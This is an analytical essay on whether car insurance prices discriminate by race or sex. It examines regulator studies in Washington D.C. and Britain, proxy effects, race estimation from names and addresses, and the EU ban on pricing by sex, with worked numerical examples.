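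*Rating Automobile Insurance* (Lynch, 2021), later testimony to state legislators, includes trade association figures that appear to be loss ratios. In Chicago they were 55.0% in minority neighborhoods and 53.8% in others. In the rest of Illinois they were 57.2% and 58.5%. If insurers outside Chicago had all charged minority neighborhoods 20% too much, a loss ratio of 58.5% would have fallen to about 49%. The reported ratio was 57.2%, so a general overcharge of that size seems unlikely. The figures don't rule out a smaller overcharge, or overcharges by some companies that were offset by others.

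### The records that would settle it

To find out whether a factor is a proxy, a regulator would need to link the insurer's pricing formula, its customers' claims and their race, which the studies so far have examined separately. The regulator could then fit a model that predicts claims from race and all the insurer's factors, and compare a factor's weight in that model with what the insurer charges for it. The difference would be the proxy effect, like the 60 in the example. This avoids the error of testing prices alone.

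The records would have to cover individual policies and show the limits each customer bought, the price tier and, if the insurer uses it, the mileage. There would also have to be many of them. Even in the lowest tenth of scores, the FTC found only 12 collision claims a year per 100 cars, and its estimates for minority drivers sometimes jumped from one score band to the next because the data included so few of these drivers. When the FTC planned a similar study of home insurance, the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, called for data from more insurers, more control variables, and records complete enough to check against the companies' official accounts. Even with better data, race could still be correlated with an unrecorded variable that affects claims, as may have happened with theft.

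Insurers are unlikely to assemble such a dataset on their own. The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz (2020) suggest requiring companies to collect and disclose data on protected traits, and to use models that isolate the predictive power of the other variables. Harbour pointed to Texas as an example to follow in collecting the data. The state's insurance department obtained policy records from six large insurers for studies published in 2004 and 2005, and matched them to each customer's race in Department of Public Safety files.

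## Which factors may justify a price gap between groups

Two regulators have used insurers' records to study whether drivers from minority groups pay too much. Both found large gaps in premiums and in claims costs. The insurance department in Washington, D.C., then questioned the factors that insurers use, whereas the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) concluded that risk explains nearly all of the premium gap. The two regulators had different data, and they also differed on what counts as an explanation.

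### Washington's definition

The Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (DISB) had already approved the city's car insurance rates as not unfairly discriminatory, but it suspected that factors that pass review individually could together produce higher prices for one racial group. It collected records from 23 insurers for January 2019 to December 2021 and published the final version of its *Report on Market Conduct Examination* in November 2024 (DISB, 2024).

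Under DISB's definition, premiums are "racially equitable" if the average premium differs little enough between racial groups after the analyst accounts for certain factors. This is conditional demographic parity, but the definition does not specify how to measure the difference, how small it must be, or which factors the analyst may account for.

DISB measured the difference with a linear regression of premiums on race, adding other factors step by step to see how much of the gap remained. It set no limit on the size of the gap. In future, it might require action from insurers whose gap is above the median, or set a limit that tightens each year. For the last blank, DISB described three ways in which a factor can qualify:

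1. It has a "rational explanation", meaning a plausible story about how it contributes to losses that an educated layperson would readily understand. The insurer doesn't have to prove causation.
2. DISB doesn't expect it to correlate strongly with race. Gender is the example.
3. It passes a balancing test, because it does more to predict claims than to stand in for race. DISB had not yet designed this test, so it played no part in the study.

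A factor that doesn't correlate with race can't explain much of a racial gap, so whether a factor justifies the gap depends mainly on whether there is a rational explanation for its link to risk. For example, an insurance lobbyist had told Congress that credit scores track hard braking and acceleration. DISB would allow an insurer to use hard braking itself, because it is clear why hard braking leads to crashes. If the insurer used a stand-in for hard braking, DISB would want a balancing test.

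This rule guards against arbitrary correlations, but a factor that is easy to explain can still differ by race. Driving records have an obvious link to crashes, and DISB allows them, though it says that Black and Hispanic drivers have more infractions on record and that this may reflect police enforcement rather than driving. DISB was not entirely consistent about marital status, which it named as a possible proxy for race but then included among the factors that explained part of the gap.

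### Higher premiums and even higher losses

DISB inferred each driver's race with BIFSG and analyzed policies that cover one driver and one car, which make up 64% of the city's car policies. Black drivers paid an average of $1,031 a year, 1.46 times the $705 that white drivers paid. For 237,595 policies from 2019 and 2020, DISB could also compare premiums with losses.

| Inferred race | Average premium | Average losses | Losses per dollar of premium |
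|---|---|---|---|
| White | $710 | $256 | $0.36 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | $735 | $280 | $0.38 |
| Hispanic | $859 | $370 | $0.43 |
| Black | $1,024 | $612 | $0.60 |

Black drivers' losses were 2.38 times those of white drivers, and insurers paid out about 1.65 times as much per dollar of premium for Black drivers. Black drivers therefore paid too much by the parity standard but too little by the calibration standard. Giving them the same loss ratio as white drivers would have raised their average premium from $1,024 to about $1,690.

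Fixed expenses can't fully explain the difference in loss ratios, because each extra dollar of expected losses should still add at least a dollar to the premium. In the table, Black drivers' losses were $355 higher than white drivers', but their premiums were only $314 higher.

Actual losses over two years may still differ from what insurers could have expected. The pandemic cut driving in 2020, possibly by more for people who could work from home. The American Academy of Actuaries, responding to the draft in *Report on Market Conduct Examination* (2024), warned against drawing broad conclusions about which group is more profitable without clearly understanding whether the premium and loss data match.

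The Academy also asked DISB to define "harm", because a higher average premium for one group is not in itself harm in the legal or actuarial sense. NAMIC (2024), a trade association of mutual insurers, called the study's method flawed and said the results did not support a finding of unfair discrimination even if the method were accepted. That reading is reasonable under the traditional rate standard, but it doesn't answer DISB's question of whether prices that meet the standard can still be inequitable.

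DISB distinguished between losses and driving. It said there was no evidence that Black and Hispanic drivers drive less safely, and in DISB's *DC Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking Reveals Findings of Study* (2024), Commissioner Karima Woods said she wanted premiums to "reflect actual driving risk". A driver can cost an insurer more without driving any worse. DISB notes that wealthier drivers can pay for some damage themselves instead of claiming, often park off the street, and probably have better roads in their neighborhoods. Legal Aid DC (2026) therefore wants the department to make more use of crash and traffic safety data. An actuary would reply that the insurer has to pay claims whatever their cause, so if premiums reflected driving alone, someone else would have to cover the losses linked to street parking and potholes.

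### The $271 that remained

After DISB accounted for factors including the driver's age and record and the car's age, the gap between Black and white drivers fell to $295. Adding marital status, liability limits, earlier lapses in coverage and a few other factors reduced it to $271. The allowed factors explained only about 17% of the gap.

The $271 can't be treated as an overcharge, because the regression left out the make, model and value of the car and the number of miles driven. The American Academy of Actuaries pointed out that it also left out the deductible and whether the customer bought full or liability-only coverage. The type of coverage alone could make a large difference to a premium. The Academy added that DISB had sorted driving records into just three categories, although insurers usually add a surcharge for each accident or conviction.

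DISB also left past claims out of the main regression because it had only three years of data and couldn't track drivers who switched insurers. It estimated that a claim raised a driver's next premium by about $30. Since more than 80% of drivers in every group had no claims, it concluded that such increases couldn't explain much of the gap. But the $30 is only the increase after a recent claim, and insurers also charge for claims they expect. DISB found that drivers who later made more claims had already been paying higher premiums. Expected claims could therefore explain much more of the gap than the increases after a claim do.

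Insurers calculate premiums mechanically and don't use race, so their remaining factors must account for the rest. DISB suspects credit scores and discounts for homeowners, for education, for buying several policies, and for paying in full. It says there is arguably no rational explanation for why these predict accidents. The Consumer Federation of America's *Comments on Report on Market Conduct Examination* (2024) reports that Washington drivers with clean records paid $557 on average if their credit was excellent and $1,306 if it was poor. About 21% of Black consumers and 5% of white consumers had scores below 620. If everyone below 620 paid the higher price and everyone else the lower one, credit alone would create an average gap of about $120 between the two groups.

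That calculation is rough, and it doesn't show whether credit should count as a justification. An actuary would ask whether credit predicts claims, as the FTC found it does. The Consumer Federation of America objects to the factor itself. Its *Landmark Washington Report on Unintentional Bias Finds Racial Premium Gap* (2024) says that companies should never punish people for their socioeconomic status, especially when the law makes them buy the product. If credit explained the whole $271, insurers would therefore consider the gap justified, but the Federation would take the result as proof that insurers shouldn't use credit.

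DISB had promised to propose legislation if it found that particular factors had led to unintentional bias, according to its *Initiative to Evaluate Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance*. It couldn't identify any because it lacked data on the factors it suspected most. Part of the gap may come from sales channels rather than rating factors. Agents gave lower quotes than other channels, and Black customers were less likely to get their quotes from agents.

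### The balancing test

In January 2026 DISB proposed a way to decide which factors to allow. Legal Aid DC describes three "sieves". A factor can pass because it has a rational explanation, because insurers have historically used it, or because it passes a balancing test. NAMIC's *Draft Initiative to Evaluate Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance* (2026) describes the test as a ratio:

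balancing ratio = information the factor adds about risk / share of the racial gap it explains away

A higher ratio is better for the insurer. In the balancing test, explaining much of the price gap counts against a factor, whereas in the 2024 study it counted in the insurers' favor if the factor was allowed.

NAMIC objects that DISB has not said how it will calculate either half of the ratio, and that the result can depend on the order in which DISB tests the factors. The example portfolio shows that the order can matter a lot. The earlier insurer adds 200 for a city address and 200 for high mileage, which produces a gap in average premiums of 220, with 120 from address and 100 from mileage. Since DISB hasn't settled the details, the table measures information about risk as the share of the variation in expected cost that each factor adds to the model.

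| Order of testing | Factor | Variation in cost it adds | Share of gap it explains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address first | Address | 65% | 55% | 1.2 |
| Address first | Mileage | 35% | 45% | 0.8 |
| Mileage first | Mileage | 65% | 45% | 1.4 |
| Mileage first | Address | 35% | 55% | 0.6 |

With a pass mark of 1, whichever factor DISB tests first passes and the other fails. DISB could remove this dependence on order by averaging the ratio over both orders, which gives 1.1 for mileage and 0.9 for address. Address would then fail because the groups differ more in where they live than in how far they drive. Yet address adds exactly as much to a driver's cost as mileage does, and it isn't a proxy for anything in this tariff. The ratio, at least in this form, penalizes real differences in cost as well as proxies.

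The actuaries and the consumer advocates both object to exempting familiar factors from the test. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Automobile Insurance Balancing Test* (2026) asks DISB to evaluate every variable, because exemptions for intuitive ones would be subjective and open to lobbying. It would also drop the ratio, since the two halves aren't comparable, and have the regulator use judgment to weigh predictive power against disproportionate impact. Legal Aid DC fears that exempting historical factors would preserve past discrimination. It argues that the decades of data produced by redlining don't justify pricing by areas that merely reflect segregation. It supports a balancing test but also wants insurers to show that no less discriminatory alternative predicts nearly as well. It wants explicit protections in the insurance code for some factors, including ZIP code, credit, education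 and homeownership.

### The British study

The British dispute began in 2022, when the charity Citizens Advice reported an "ethnicity penalty" in car insurance. According to *Discriminatory Pricing*, by Hann, Lynn and colleagues, the charity had analyzed what over 18,000 of its debt clients spent on cover. People of color reported spending £250 a year more than white people. Quotes were also higher in areas with large Black and South Asian populations, and the charity said in a press release on Wired-Gov that crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density could not account for the difference. Citizens Advice estimated that 26% of people of color in England lived in the affected areas, compared with 2% of white people. The Association of British Insurers replied that "insurers never use ethnicity as a factor", according to Insurance Age's *Experts respond to “disturbing” motor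 insurance ethnicity penalty report*. That rules out direct discrimination but not the use of factors that act as proxies for ethnicity.

By 2024 the charity's estimate for its debt clients had risen to £307, after controlling for gender, age, income and disability. The charity had no claims data, so it couldn't tell whether this was a penalty or reflected a difference in cost.

The FCA could get much better data, and it published its analysis in December 2025. Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, in *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, used records from insurers with 57% of the market and kept 6.1 million policies after cleaning. The records don't include ethnicity, so they used the share of minority residents in each policyholder's neighborhood, an area of 1,000 to 3,000 people. They also had the expected claims cost that the insurer had calculated for each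 policy. Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, in *Annexes for Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity*, give the regression, which in simplified form is

log(premium) = 0.832 × log(expected claims cost) + 0.178 × minority share + other controls

The model also controls for the driver's age group, whether the area is urban, how long the policy has run, and the insurer. Because the model uses logarithms, its weights can be read as proportional changes. A policy with a 10% higher expected cost has a premium about 8% higher. At the same expected cost, drivers in a neighborhood with only minority residents would pay nearly 20% more than drivers in one with none.

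Few neighborhoods come close to either extreme, so Barakov and colleagues also reported the unexplained difference for seven places, each compared with a hypothetical all-white area. The last column below applies the published weight of 0.178 to each place's minority share.

| Place | Minority share | Average premium | Unexplained difference, as reported | Difference implied by the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
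| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 | £4 |
| Milton Keynes | 19% | £455 | £12 | £15 |
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £13 | £20 |
| Bristol | 22% | £515 | £14 | £20 |
| Brixton | 35% | £635 | £22 | £38 |
| West London | 38% | £767 | £24 | £50 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 | £46 |

In Luton the difference was almost £300 before the adjustment and £28 after it. The published weight implies £46 after the adjustment, and Barakov and colleagues don't explain why their figures are lower. The main finding still holds because £46 is a small part of £300, but the FCA's headline figure may understate the remaining difference.

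Barakov and colleagues suggest that the rest of the price gap could come from operating costs, extra charges where insurers have little data, or risks that the expected cost leaves out. In *Motor insurance pricing and local area ethnicity*, Graeme Reynolds, the FCA's director of competition, gives motoring convictions as an example and says the regulator will probably never know the cause. Reynolds concludes that differences in risk "overwhelmingly" explain the prices, and that lowering prices therefore means lowering the cost of claims.

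### The check against actual claims

The FCA's conclusion depends on whether insurers predict claims equally well everywhere. If they overestimated costs in minority areas, controlling for their predictions would hide an overcharge.

Barakov and colleagues compared expected and actual claims costs across neighborhoods. On average, expected costs exceeded actual costs by a roughly constant amount, except in the tenth of neighborhoods with the most minority residents, where the difference was slightly larger. As a percentage of expected cost, the difference shrank as the minority share rose. This is mild evidence against a general overestimate in minority areas.

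However, the claims data were poor. Actual costs were missing or zero for 53% of policies, and the researchers often couldn't tell whether a zero meant no claim. They couldn't rerun the regression with actual costs. The other 47% of policies had a positive cost, which seems far too many for a single year of cover. In Washington, 85% of drivers had no claims in the data. Some insurers may have entered something other than the claims they paid on each policy, and Barakov and colleagues acknowledge that insurers may have interpreted the request differently.

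When they removed the drivers without claims, the pattern reversed, and actual costs rose faster than expected costs as the minority share increased. They took this as a sign that claims were larger in areas with a higher minority share, in line with the higher premiums. But this comparison can't show whether the predictions were accurate, because an expected cost includes the chance that the driver won't claim, while the drivers left in the data all made claims and cost more than average.

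### What each control accepts

Controlling for an insurer's prediction treats everything that went into it as justified, including any proxies. If the test controls instead for a short list of allowed factors, real differences in cost that the list doesn't capture count as unfair. The table shows both problems for two tariffs in the example, again assuming that mileage explains the difference between the groups.

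| | Insurer prices by address | Insurer prices by address and mileage |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in average premiums | 156 | 220 |
| Part of the gap due to a proxy effect | 36 | 0 |
| Gap left after controlling for the insurer's expected cost | 0 | 0 |
| Gap left after controlling for mileage alone | 156 | 120 |

The insurer that prices by address charges exactly what it expects drivers to cost. The FCA's method would therefore show no unjustified price gap, although 36 of the gap arises because address is a proxy for group membership. The result would be the same even if the insurer had put group membership directly into its model. With mileage as the only allowed factor, Washington's method would leave 120 of the gap unexplained for an insurer that uses no proxy.

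The FCA's regression is still a good test for one kind of unfairness. If insurers added a bigger margin in minority areas than their own cost estimates justified, the excess would show up in the residual. The study found little sign of this within each firm. But because the regression also controls for the insurer, it would miss a price gap caused by minority drivers buying more often from expensive insurers.

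A regulator could avoid both faults by comparing an insurer's premiums with discrimination-free prices. The insurer that prices by address charges group A an average of 18 more than the discrimination-free price and group B an average of 18 less, which together make up the proxy effect of 36. For the insurer that also uses mileage, both differences would be zero.

That would settle how much of a gap comes from proxies, but not whether a factor such as homeownership should count if it does predict claims. The two regulators agree more on practical measures than their conclusions suggest. DISB also wants to find out whether better infrastructure could reduce claims, and it suggests subsidies or tax credits for disadvantages that insurance pricing can't fix. In a July 2026 letter quoted in Beyond the Vote (2026), Anne Pardoe of Citizens Advice accepted that the pricing of risk largely explained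 the differences the FCA had found, but was disappointed that the FCA had not explored ways to help people with higher insurance costs.

### The missing records

Each regulator has data that the other lacks. The FCA has insurers' expected costs but knows only the ethnic makeup of neighborhoods, and its claims data are unreliable. DISB has an estimate of each driver's race and usable loss data for many policies, but no expected costs or credit scores. A decisive study would need expected costs, credit scores, estimates of race and usable loss data for the same drivers, including those who never made a claim.

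DISB's next study will fill only some of the gaps in the evidence. DISB's *Unintentional Bias Claims Analysis* sets out a plan to collect 2022–2024 claims from the city's ten largest car insurance groups and find out why losses differ by race. The study will compare claim size and type, deductibles and lawyer involvement, and look for links with street lighting, potholes and speed cameras. According to the plan, Black drivers' losses were 2.38 times white drivers' after controlling for driver and vehicle characteristics, but the 2024 report gives that figure as a plain ratio of averages. The new study could show how much of the difference remains after such controls.

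The American Academy of Actuaries' *Data Call* (2026) reads the draft request as covering only policies with claims, which would make it impossible to calculate how often each group claims. It also recommends adding police and telematics data, since insurers never hear about accidents that drivers settle privately. NAMIC's *Draft Private Passenger Auto Claims and Policy Data Call* (2026) objects that the request omits premiums and the main rating factors, including credit scores, and argues that DISB can't run a credible balancing test without them.

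Addressing both criticisms would make the study more informative. But NAMIC also asks DISB, on privacy grounds, to accept coded identifiers and broader geographic areas instead of names and street addresses. DISB needs names and addresses to estimate race. Unless someone else makes those estimates first, DISB would have detailed records of claims and prices but no good way to compare Black and white drivers.

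## Whether groups can be compared when race is not recorded

DISB has to ask for names and addresses because insurers' records rarely show a customer's race. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, attribute this to legal prohibitions, customers' reluctance to answer, and worries about how companies would use the answers. Rules against discrimination therefore often restrict the data that would help detect it. Similarly, US lenders generally may not ask about race when someone applies for a credit card or car loan, but they must for a mortgage, so much of the evidence on estimating race comes from mortgage records.

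Without group data, an auditor can't calculate what each group pays on average, and an insurer can't work out discrimination-free prices. Both usually use estimates instead.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

Colorado's draft test requires BIFSG, which applies Bayes' rule to three facts about a person. With r for the racial group, s for the surname, f for the first name and g for the neighborhood,

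P(r | s, f, g) = P(r | s) × P(f | r) × P(g | r) / (the same product summed over all groups)

The calculation starts from the racial makeup of people with that surname. It then gives more weight to groups in which the first name is common and to groups whose members often live in that neighborhood. The table shows the calculation for an invented driver, Ruth Coleman, using invented figures.

| | Black | White | Other |
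|---|---|---|---|
| Chance from the surname alone | 35% | 55% | 10% |
| People with her first name, per 1,000 in the group | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Chance after adding the first name | 29% | 67% | 4% |
| People in her neighborhood, per 100,000 in the group | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Chance after adding the neighborhood | 75% | 22% | 3% |

For the first name, the products are 0.35 × 2 = 0.70, 0.55 × 3 = 1.65 and 0.10 × 1 = 0.10. Dividing 0.70 by their total of 2.45 gives 29%. The neighborhood then reverses the result. R-bloggers' *Testing racial predictions with BISG* (2026) finds a similar pattern in real data for someone named Mary Johnson. Her chance of being Black is 34% from her surname alone, 74% with her location added, and 72% with her first name also added. According to *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023), first names should help most in identifying Black people, who often share surnames with white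 people but have distinctive first names.

Multiplying the three terms is valid only if names and neighborhoods are unrelated among people of the same race. They are often related, because relatives with the same surname live near each other, and because Korean and Vietnamese Americans, whom the method puts in one group, have different surnames and tend to live in different places.

The official lists also omit rare names. The Census Bureau's April 2026 figures cover 156,620 surnames and 53,616 first names, but about 10% of Americans have a surname that isn't included. The usual software ignores unlisted surnames when it estimates race. In *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) found that 16 to 18% of Asian voters in North Carolina and Florida had unlisted surnames, compared with 6 to 11% of white voters. They trained a neural network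 to estimate race from the spelling of the full name, which improved estimates a lot for people with unlisted surnames but only a little overall.

### How often the estimates are right

North Carolina voter records include self-reported race, so researchers can check the estimates against it. Xin and colleagues gave each of 1.85 million voters with driver's licenses the most likely BIFSG label. About 81% of the labels were right, but the errors were uneven.

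| Group | Members who got the right label | Labels for this group that were right |
|---|---|---|
| White | 91% | 86% |
| Hispanic | 79% | 74% |
| Black | 65% | 74% |
| Asian | 57% | 67% |
| Other | 13% | 20% |

Xin and colleagues report the last column as accuracy. For Black voters it looks better than the middle column because it leaves out those whom the method labeled as something else. The method labeled about 140,000 of them, nearly a third, as white.

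The probabilities behind the labels are more reliable on average. Dasanaike and Imai found them reasonably well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of people given a 70% chance of belonging to a group do belong to it. They can still be wrong about particular places. Estimates based only on surnames and addresses were off by an average of 7.9 percentage points for the Black share of a North Carolina neighborhood.

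The errors also vary with income. Among voters with unlisted surnames, the estimates were worst for white people in the poorest neighborhoods and for Black and Hispanic people in the richest. Argyle and Barber (2024) had already identified this kind of problem in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*. The pattern matters for insurance because premiums also vary between rich and poor neighborhoods.

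### How errors change a measured gap

Suppose an auditor of the example portfolio doesn't know which group each driver belongs to. The insurer prices by address alone, charging 580 in the city and 320 in the country, so the true gap in average premium between A and B drivers is 156. If the auditor mislabels a random 20% of each group, each labeled group includes some drivers from the other, and the measured gap shrinks to 94.

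Now suppose the auditor infers the group from the address, labeling every city driver A and every country driver B. Again 20% of the labels are wrong, but the measured gap grows to 260 because the auditor has moved the B drivers with high premiums into A and the A drivers with low premiums into B. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives a lending example in which the same kind of mislabeling turns a true gap of 40 percentage points in approval rates into a measured gap of 100.

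The auditor could use the probabilities instead of labels, counting each city driver as 0.8 of an A driver and 0.2 of a B driver. For this insurer, that gives the true gap of 156, but only because neighbors pay the same whatever their group. The insurer that also charges for mileage, which is higher in group A, has a true gap of 220, and this method misses the part that comes from price differences between neighbors in different groups.

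| How the auditor assigns groups | Insurer prices by address | Insurer prices by address and mileage |
|---|---|---|
| True groups | 156 | 220 |
| Labels with random errors | 94 | 132 |
| Labels based on address | 260 | 260 |
| Probabilities based on address | 156 | 156 |

Chen and colleagues found the pattern in the last column when they estimated race from location in about 17 million mortgage applications. Their estimates of the racial gaps in approval were too large when they used labels and too small when they used probabilities. Raising the probability required to assign a label from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants without one from 6.5% to 63%, and tended to make the overstatement worse.

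This had already been disputed in lending, where the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) used surnames and addresses to estimate borrowers' race and ethnicity in a case against the car lender Ally. *Using Publicly Available Information to Proxy for Unidentified Race and Ethnicity* (CFPB, 2014) describes the method. The case ended in a $98 million settlement, and critics questioned whether such estimates could support penalties of that size.

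For car insurance, Xin and colleagues matched the North Carolina voters to average monthly premiums for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code. By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 higher than white voters'. With BIFSG labels, the gap was $3.42, or 29% more. Mixing up the groups would by itself have reduced the gap to $1.71, but the labeling errors were also related to premiums, which widened the gap by more than the mixing narrowed it. After controls for age, gender and neighborhood income, poverty and unemployment, the labels still overstated the Black-white gap by 31%. For Hispanic voters, the labels slightly understated the gap before controls.

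That 29% is a poor guide to other studies. The premiums in this dataset differ only by ZIP code, age and gender, so location affects them much more than it would in a real portfolio, where premiums also depend on driving records and credit.

DISB also used labels, giving each driver the most likely of seven. Zhang (2018), who compared several methods on mortgage data, recommends this method where an analysis has to classify people. DISB noted that the estimates can be calibrated, but that is a reason to use the probabilities, since labeling removes the difference between a 51% chance and a 99% chance. Washington has long banned pricing by territory, which should weaken the link between address and premium, so it is hard to say whether the $326 gap is too high or too low.

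Estimating race also makes it harder to test for proxies. If the auditor infers the group entirely from the address, the two variables are identical, and no regression can separate them. Adding names helps, but the estimate still depends partly on location, whose effect the auditor wants to isolate. Derby, Dowd and Mortenson (2024) point out in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for BIFSG Disparity Estimates* that ordinary standard errors also leave out the uncertainty about race. Huang and Hooker's correction for fixed price formulas doesn't account for that uncertainty, so an audit may need both their correction and an adjustment for estimated race.

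### When the data allow many answers

Sometimes no method can recover the true gap between groups. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) considers an auditor with two sets of records. One links names and addresses to decisions and the other links them to race, but nothing links race to decisions directly.

At the insurer that charges for mileage, 325 city drivers pay 650 and 175 pay 450. The auditor knows that 100 of these 500 drivers belong to B, but not which ones. In the country, 175 drivers pay 450 and 325 pay 250, and 100 of them belong to A. If the city's B drivers all pay 450 and the country's A drivers all pay 450, the gap between the groups' average prices is 260. If the city's B drivers all pay 650 and the country's A drivers all pay 250, the gap is 100. The true gap is 220, but the records are consistent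 with anything from 100 to 260. This range would be the same for a portfolio a thousand times larger with the same proportions.

Kallus and colleagues prove that this happens with yes-or-no decisions unless the names and addresses perfectly predict either the decision or the group. The insurer that prices by address alone is an exception because the address determines the premium. An auditor can also get a single answer by assuming that people with the same name and address details have the same average outcomes whatever their race, but Kallus and colleagues think this assumption is often unrealistic.

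They calculated the possible range for a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications, using county and income to predict race. The ranges were wide, and all of them included both the true gap and zero. BIFSG might have narrowed them, but it needs surnames, which the public data did not include. Even a wide range can be useful if it excludes zero, as the range from 100 to 260 does. If a range falls partly within and partly outside a regulator's tolerance, the regulator could treat it as "insufficient information", as Huang and Hooker do with confidence intervals.

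Another method, which Xin and colleagues describe, assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome once race, location and other recorded factors are known. This assumption is more plausible for insurers, which don't normally price by surname. It could still fail if, say, Korean and Vietnamese customers paid different premiums for reasons not recorded in the data.

### Other sources of group data

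An auditor can avoid guessing anyone's race by comparing neighborhoods, as Huang and Hooker did in Illinois and the FCA did in Britain, but the result describes areas rather than individuals. In the example, the city is 80% A and the country 20% A, and their prices differ by 260. A regression of price on the share of A residents would extrapolate to a gap of 433 between an all-A area and an all-B area, although the average A driver pays only 156 more than the average B driver. Controlling for expected cost, as the FCA did, reduces this problem, but the comparison is still between areas.

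Asking customers gives better data on those who answer. US lenders may invite applicants to state their race voluntarily, on the understanding that the answer won't affect the decision and serves only to check compliance. But the people who answer may differ from those who don't. If half of the city's A drivers refused and everyone else answered, the measured gap for the insurer that prices by address would fall from 156 to 121. The auditor could correct this by giving double weight to the city's A drivers who did answer, but only if the auditor knew how many had refused.

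A trusted third party could hold the race data instead. An insurer would send it premiums and rating factors, and the third party would match them to race and return only results for whole groups. Xin and colleagues think this could be more transparent and statistically reliable than using estimates. The FTC and Texas studies showed that matching to government records is feasible. Matching still requires identifiers that link the two sets of records, and results for very small groups could reveal information about individuals.

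For pricing, an insurer may need the attribute for only some customers, as with the multi-task network mentioned earlier. This works best if those who disclose it resemble others in their group with the same rating factors. Small groups may still provide too little data. If a random tenth of the example portfolio answered, the insurer would have about 10 city drivers from group B. At a 10% claim rate, they would together make about one claim a year, far too few to estimate their expected cost.

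### The privacy objection

Customers who are asked their race may reasonably fear that the insurer will use it against them or expose it in a data breach. Kallus and colleagues report that fear of discrimination already makes people reluctant to tell health plans their race. An insurer can avoid asking by estimating race, but it then assigns customers a race without their consent, and they may never get the chance to correct it.

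The usual reply is that without race data, nobody can measure how much proxies affect prices. Anyone with a list of names and addresses can also use BIFSG to estimate race, so leaving race off the form provides limited protection. These are good reasons to give the data to an auditor but weaker reasons to give it to the insurer, because self-reported race is more accurate than an estimate and so more useful to anyone who wants to misuse it. A third party that keeps individual answers from pricing staff would address much of the objection, but customers would still have to trust it with their records.

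## What fairness rules do to prices and coverage

Defenders of actuarial pricing predict that fairness rules will raise costs, drive low-risk customers out of insurance, or lead insurers to charge for the banned trait through other factors. These predictions are easiest to check for rules about sex, because insurers have recorded customers' sex far more often than their race. A rule that makes women pay 50 more and men 50 less moves money between customers, and people will disagree about whether that is a cost. When customers give up cover they would have bought at a price matching their risk, they lose out and nobody else benefits. There is fairly good evidence of transfers but little evidence of lost cover.

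### The European ban on pricing by sex

A 2004 EU directive required equal treatment of men and women in the supply of goods and services, including insurance, but it allowed an exception. According to *CJEU*, a case summary by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, member states could keep sex-based premiums if they chose to before December 21, 2007, and if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used the exception. According to *Injustice by Generalization*, two Belgian men objected to paying more for life insurance than women of the same age. They and the consumer association Test-Achats challenged the Belgian law.

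On March 1, 2011, the Court of Justice struck down the exception on the narrow ground that it had no time limit (*Judgment of the Court*, 2011). Member states could have departed forever from the equal treatment that Articles 21 and 23 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantee. The Court gave insurers until December 21, 2012 to change their prices. Like the one in Manhart, the ban applies even where reliable statistics support the difference, as New Law Journal's *Court rules gender-based insurance premiums are unlawful* (2011) explains.

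Lima Rego (2014), in *Statistics as a basis for discrimination in the insurance business*, calls the ruling a sharp turn away from the view that insurers may use almost any factor with actuarial support. The Association of British Insurers had spent a decade fighting a ban on gender-based pricing. Its acting director general, Maggie Craig, said in Insurance Age's *Insurance industry dismayed by ECJ ruling* that using gender where it is relevant to the risk gives both men and women a more accurate price. Slides from the Society of Actuaries in Ireland (2012) note that reinsurers could still use gender and that the ban did not yet cover members of occupational pension schemes.

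### What the ban did to premiums

Research for the Association of British Insurers forecast that car insurance could cost young women 25% more. Girl Motor, a broker for women drivers, forecast a 30% increase in Insurance Times' *Rulings on age discrimination could be next, warns Girl Motor director*. Both organisations had reasons to stress the harm, and neither forecast shows what insurers later charged.

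Boonen and colleagues fitted boosted trees, with and without gender as a variable, to French car policies from 2009 and 2010, before the ban. Women's average premium was 74% of men's with gender in the model and 89% without it. If half the customers are women and total premiums stay the same, women's premiums rise by about 11% and men's fall by about 8%. These are averages over all ages, so a 25% rise for young women is not implausible. The figures need some caution because the 89% comes from a table that conflicts with the paper's text, which describes the reversal mentioned earlier, in which women end up paying more than men in the same dataset.

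The split between men and women also depends on insurers' margins. *Injustice by Generalization* reports that people see the insurance industry as the winner from the change. That would make sense if insurers raised women's premiums by more than they cut men's, but checking this would require data on premiums and claims by sex. Boonen and colleagues note that many EU insurers now avoid collecting gender data, so the ban has made its effects harder to measure.

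Lawyers and actuaries expected insurers to rely more on factors that correlate with sex, such as occupation. The Society of Actuaries in Ireland asked whether nursing justifies a lower premium in itself or is a proxy for gender. Suppose women cost 100 less to insure than men, and 90% of nurses are women, compared with 50% of other drivers. A model that uses occupation but not gender will give nurses a discount of 40, even if nursing has no effect on driving. The law firm Pinsent Masons warned in its guide, *Test Achats*, that charging builders more could be indirect discrimination because most builders are men, and that using shoe size as a direct proxy for sex would be unlawful.

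These warnings describe what insurers might do. Better evidence of what they did would come from comparing quotes from before and after December 2012 for drivers who differ only in occupation. If occupation became a partial proxy for sex, prices for drivers in mostly male jobs should have risen relative to those in mostly female jobs, especially at the ages where men's and women's claims differ most. Such quotes could reveal a proxy effect, but not whether insurers intended it.

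### How much accuracy a fairness rule costs

Boonen and colleagues compared several methods on the same French data. The second column below gives the root mean squared error, a measure of how far predictions typically are from actual claims.

| Price | Error | Increase over best estimate | Women's average premium as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate price | 459.1 | | 74% |
| Discrimination-free price | 461.3 | 0.5% | 88% |
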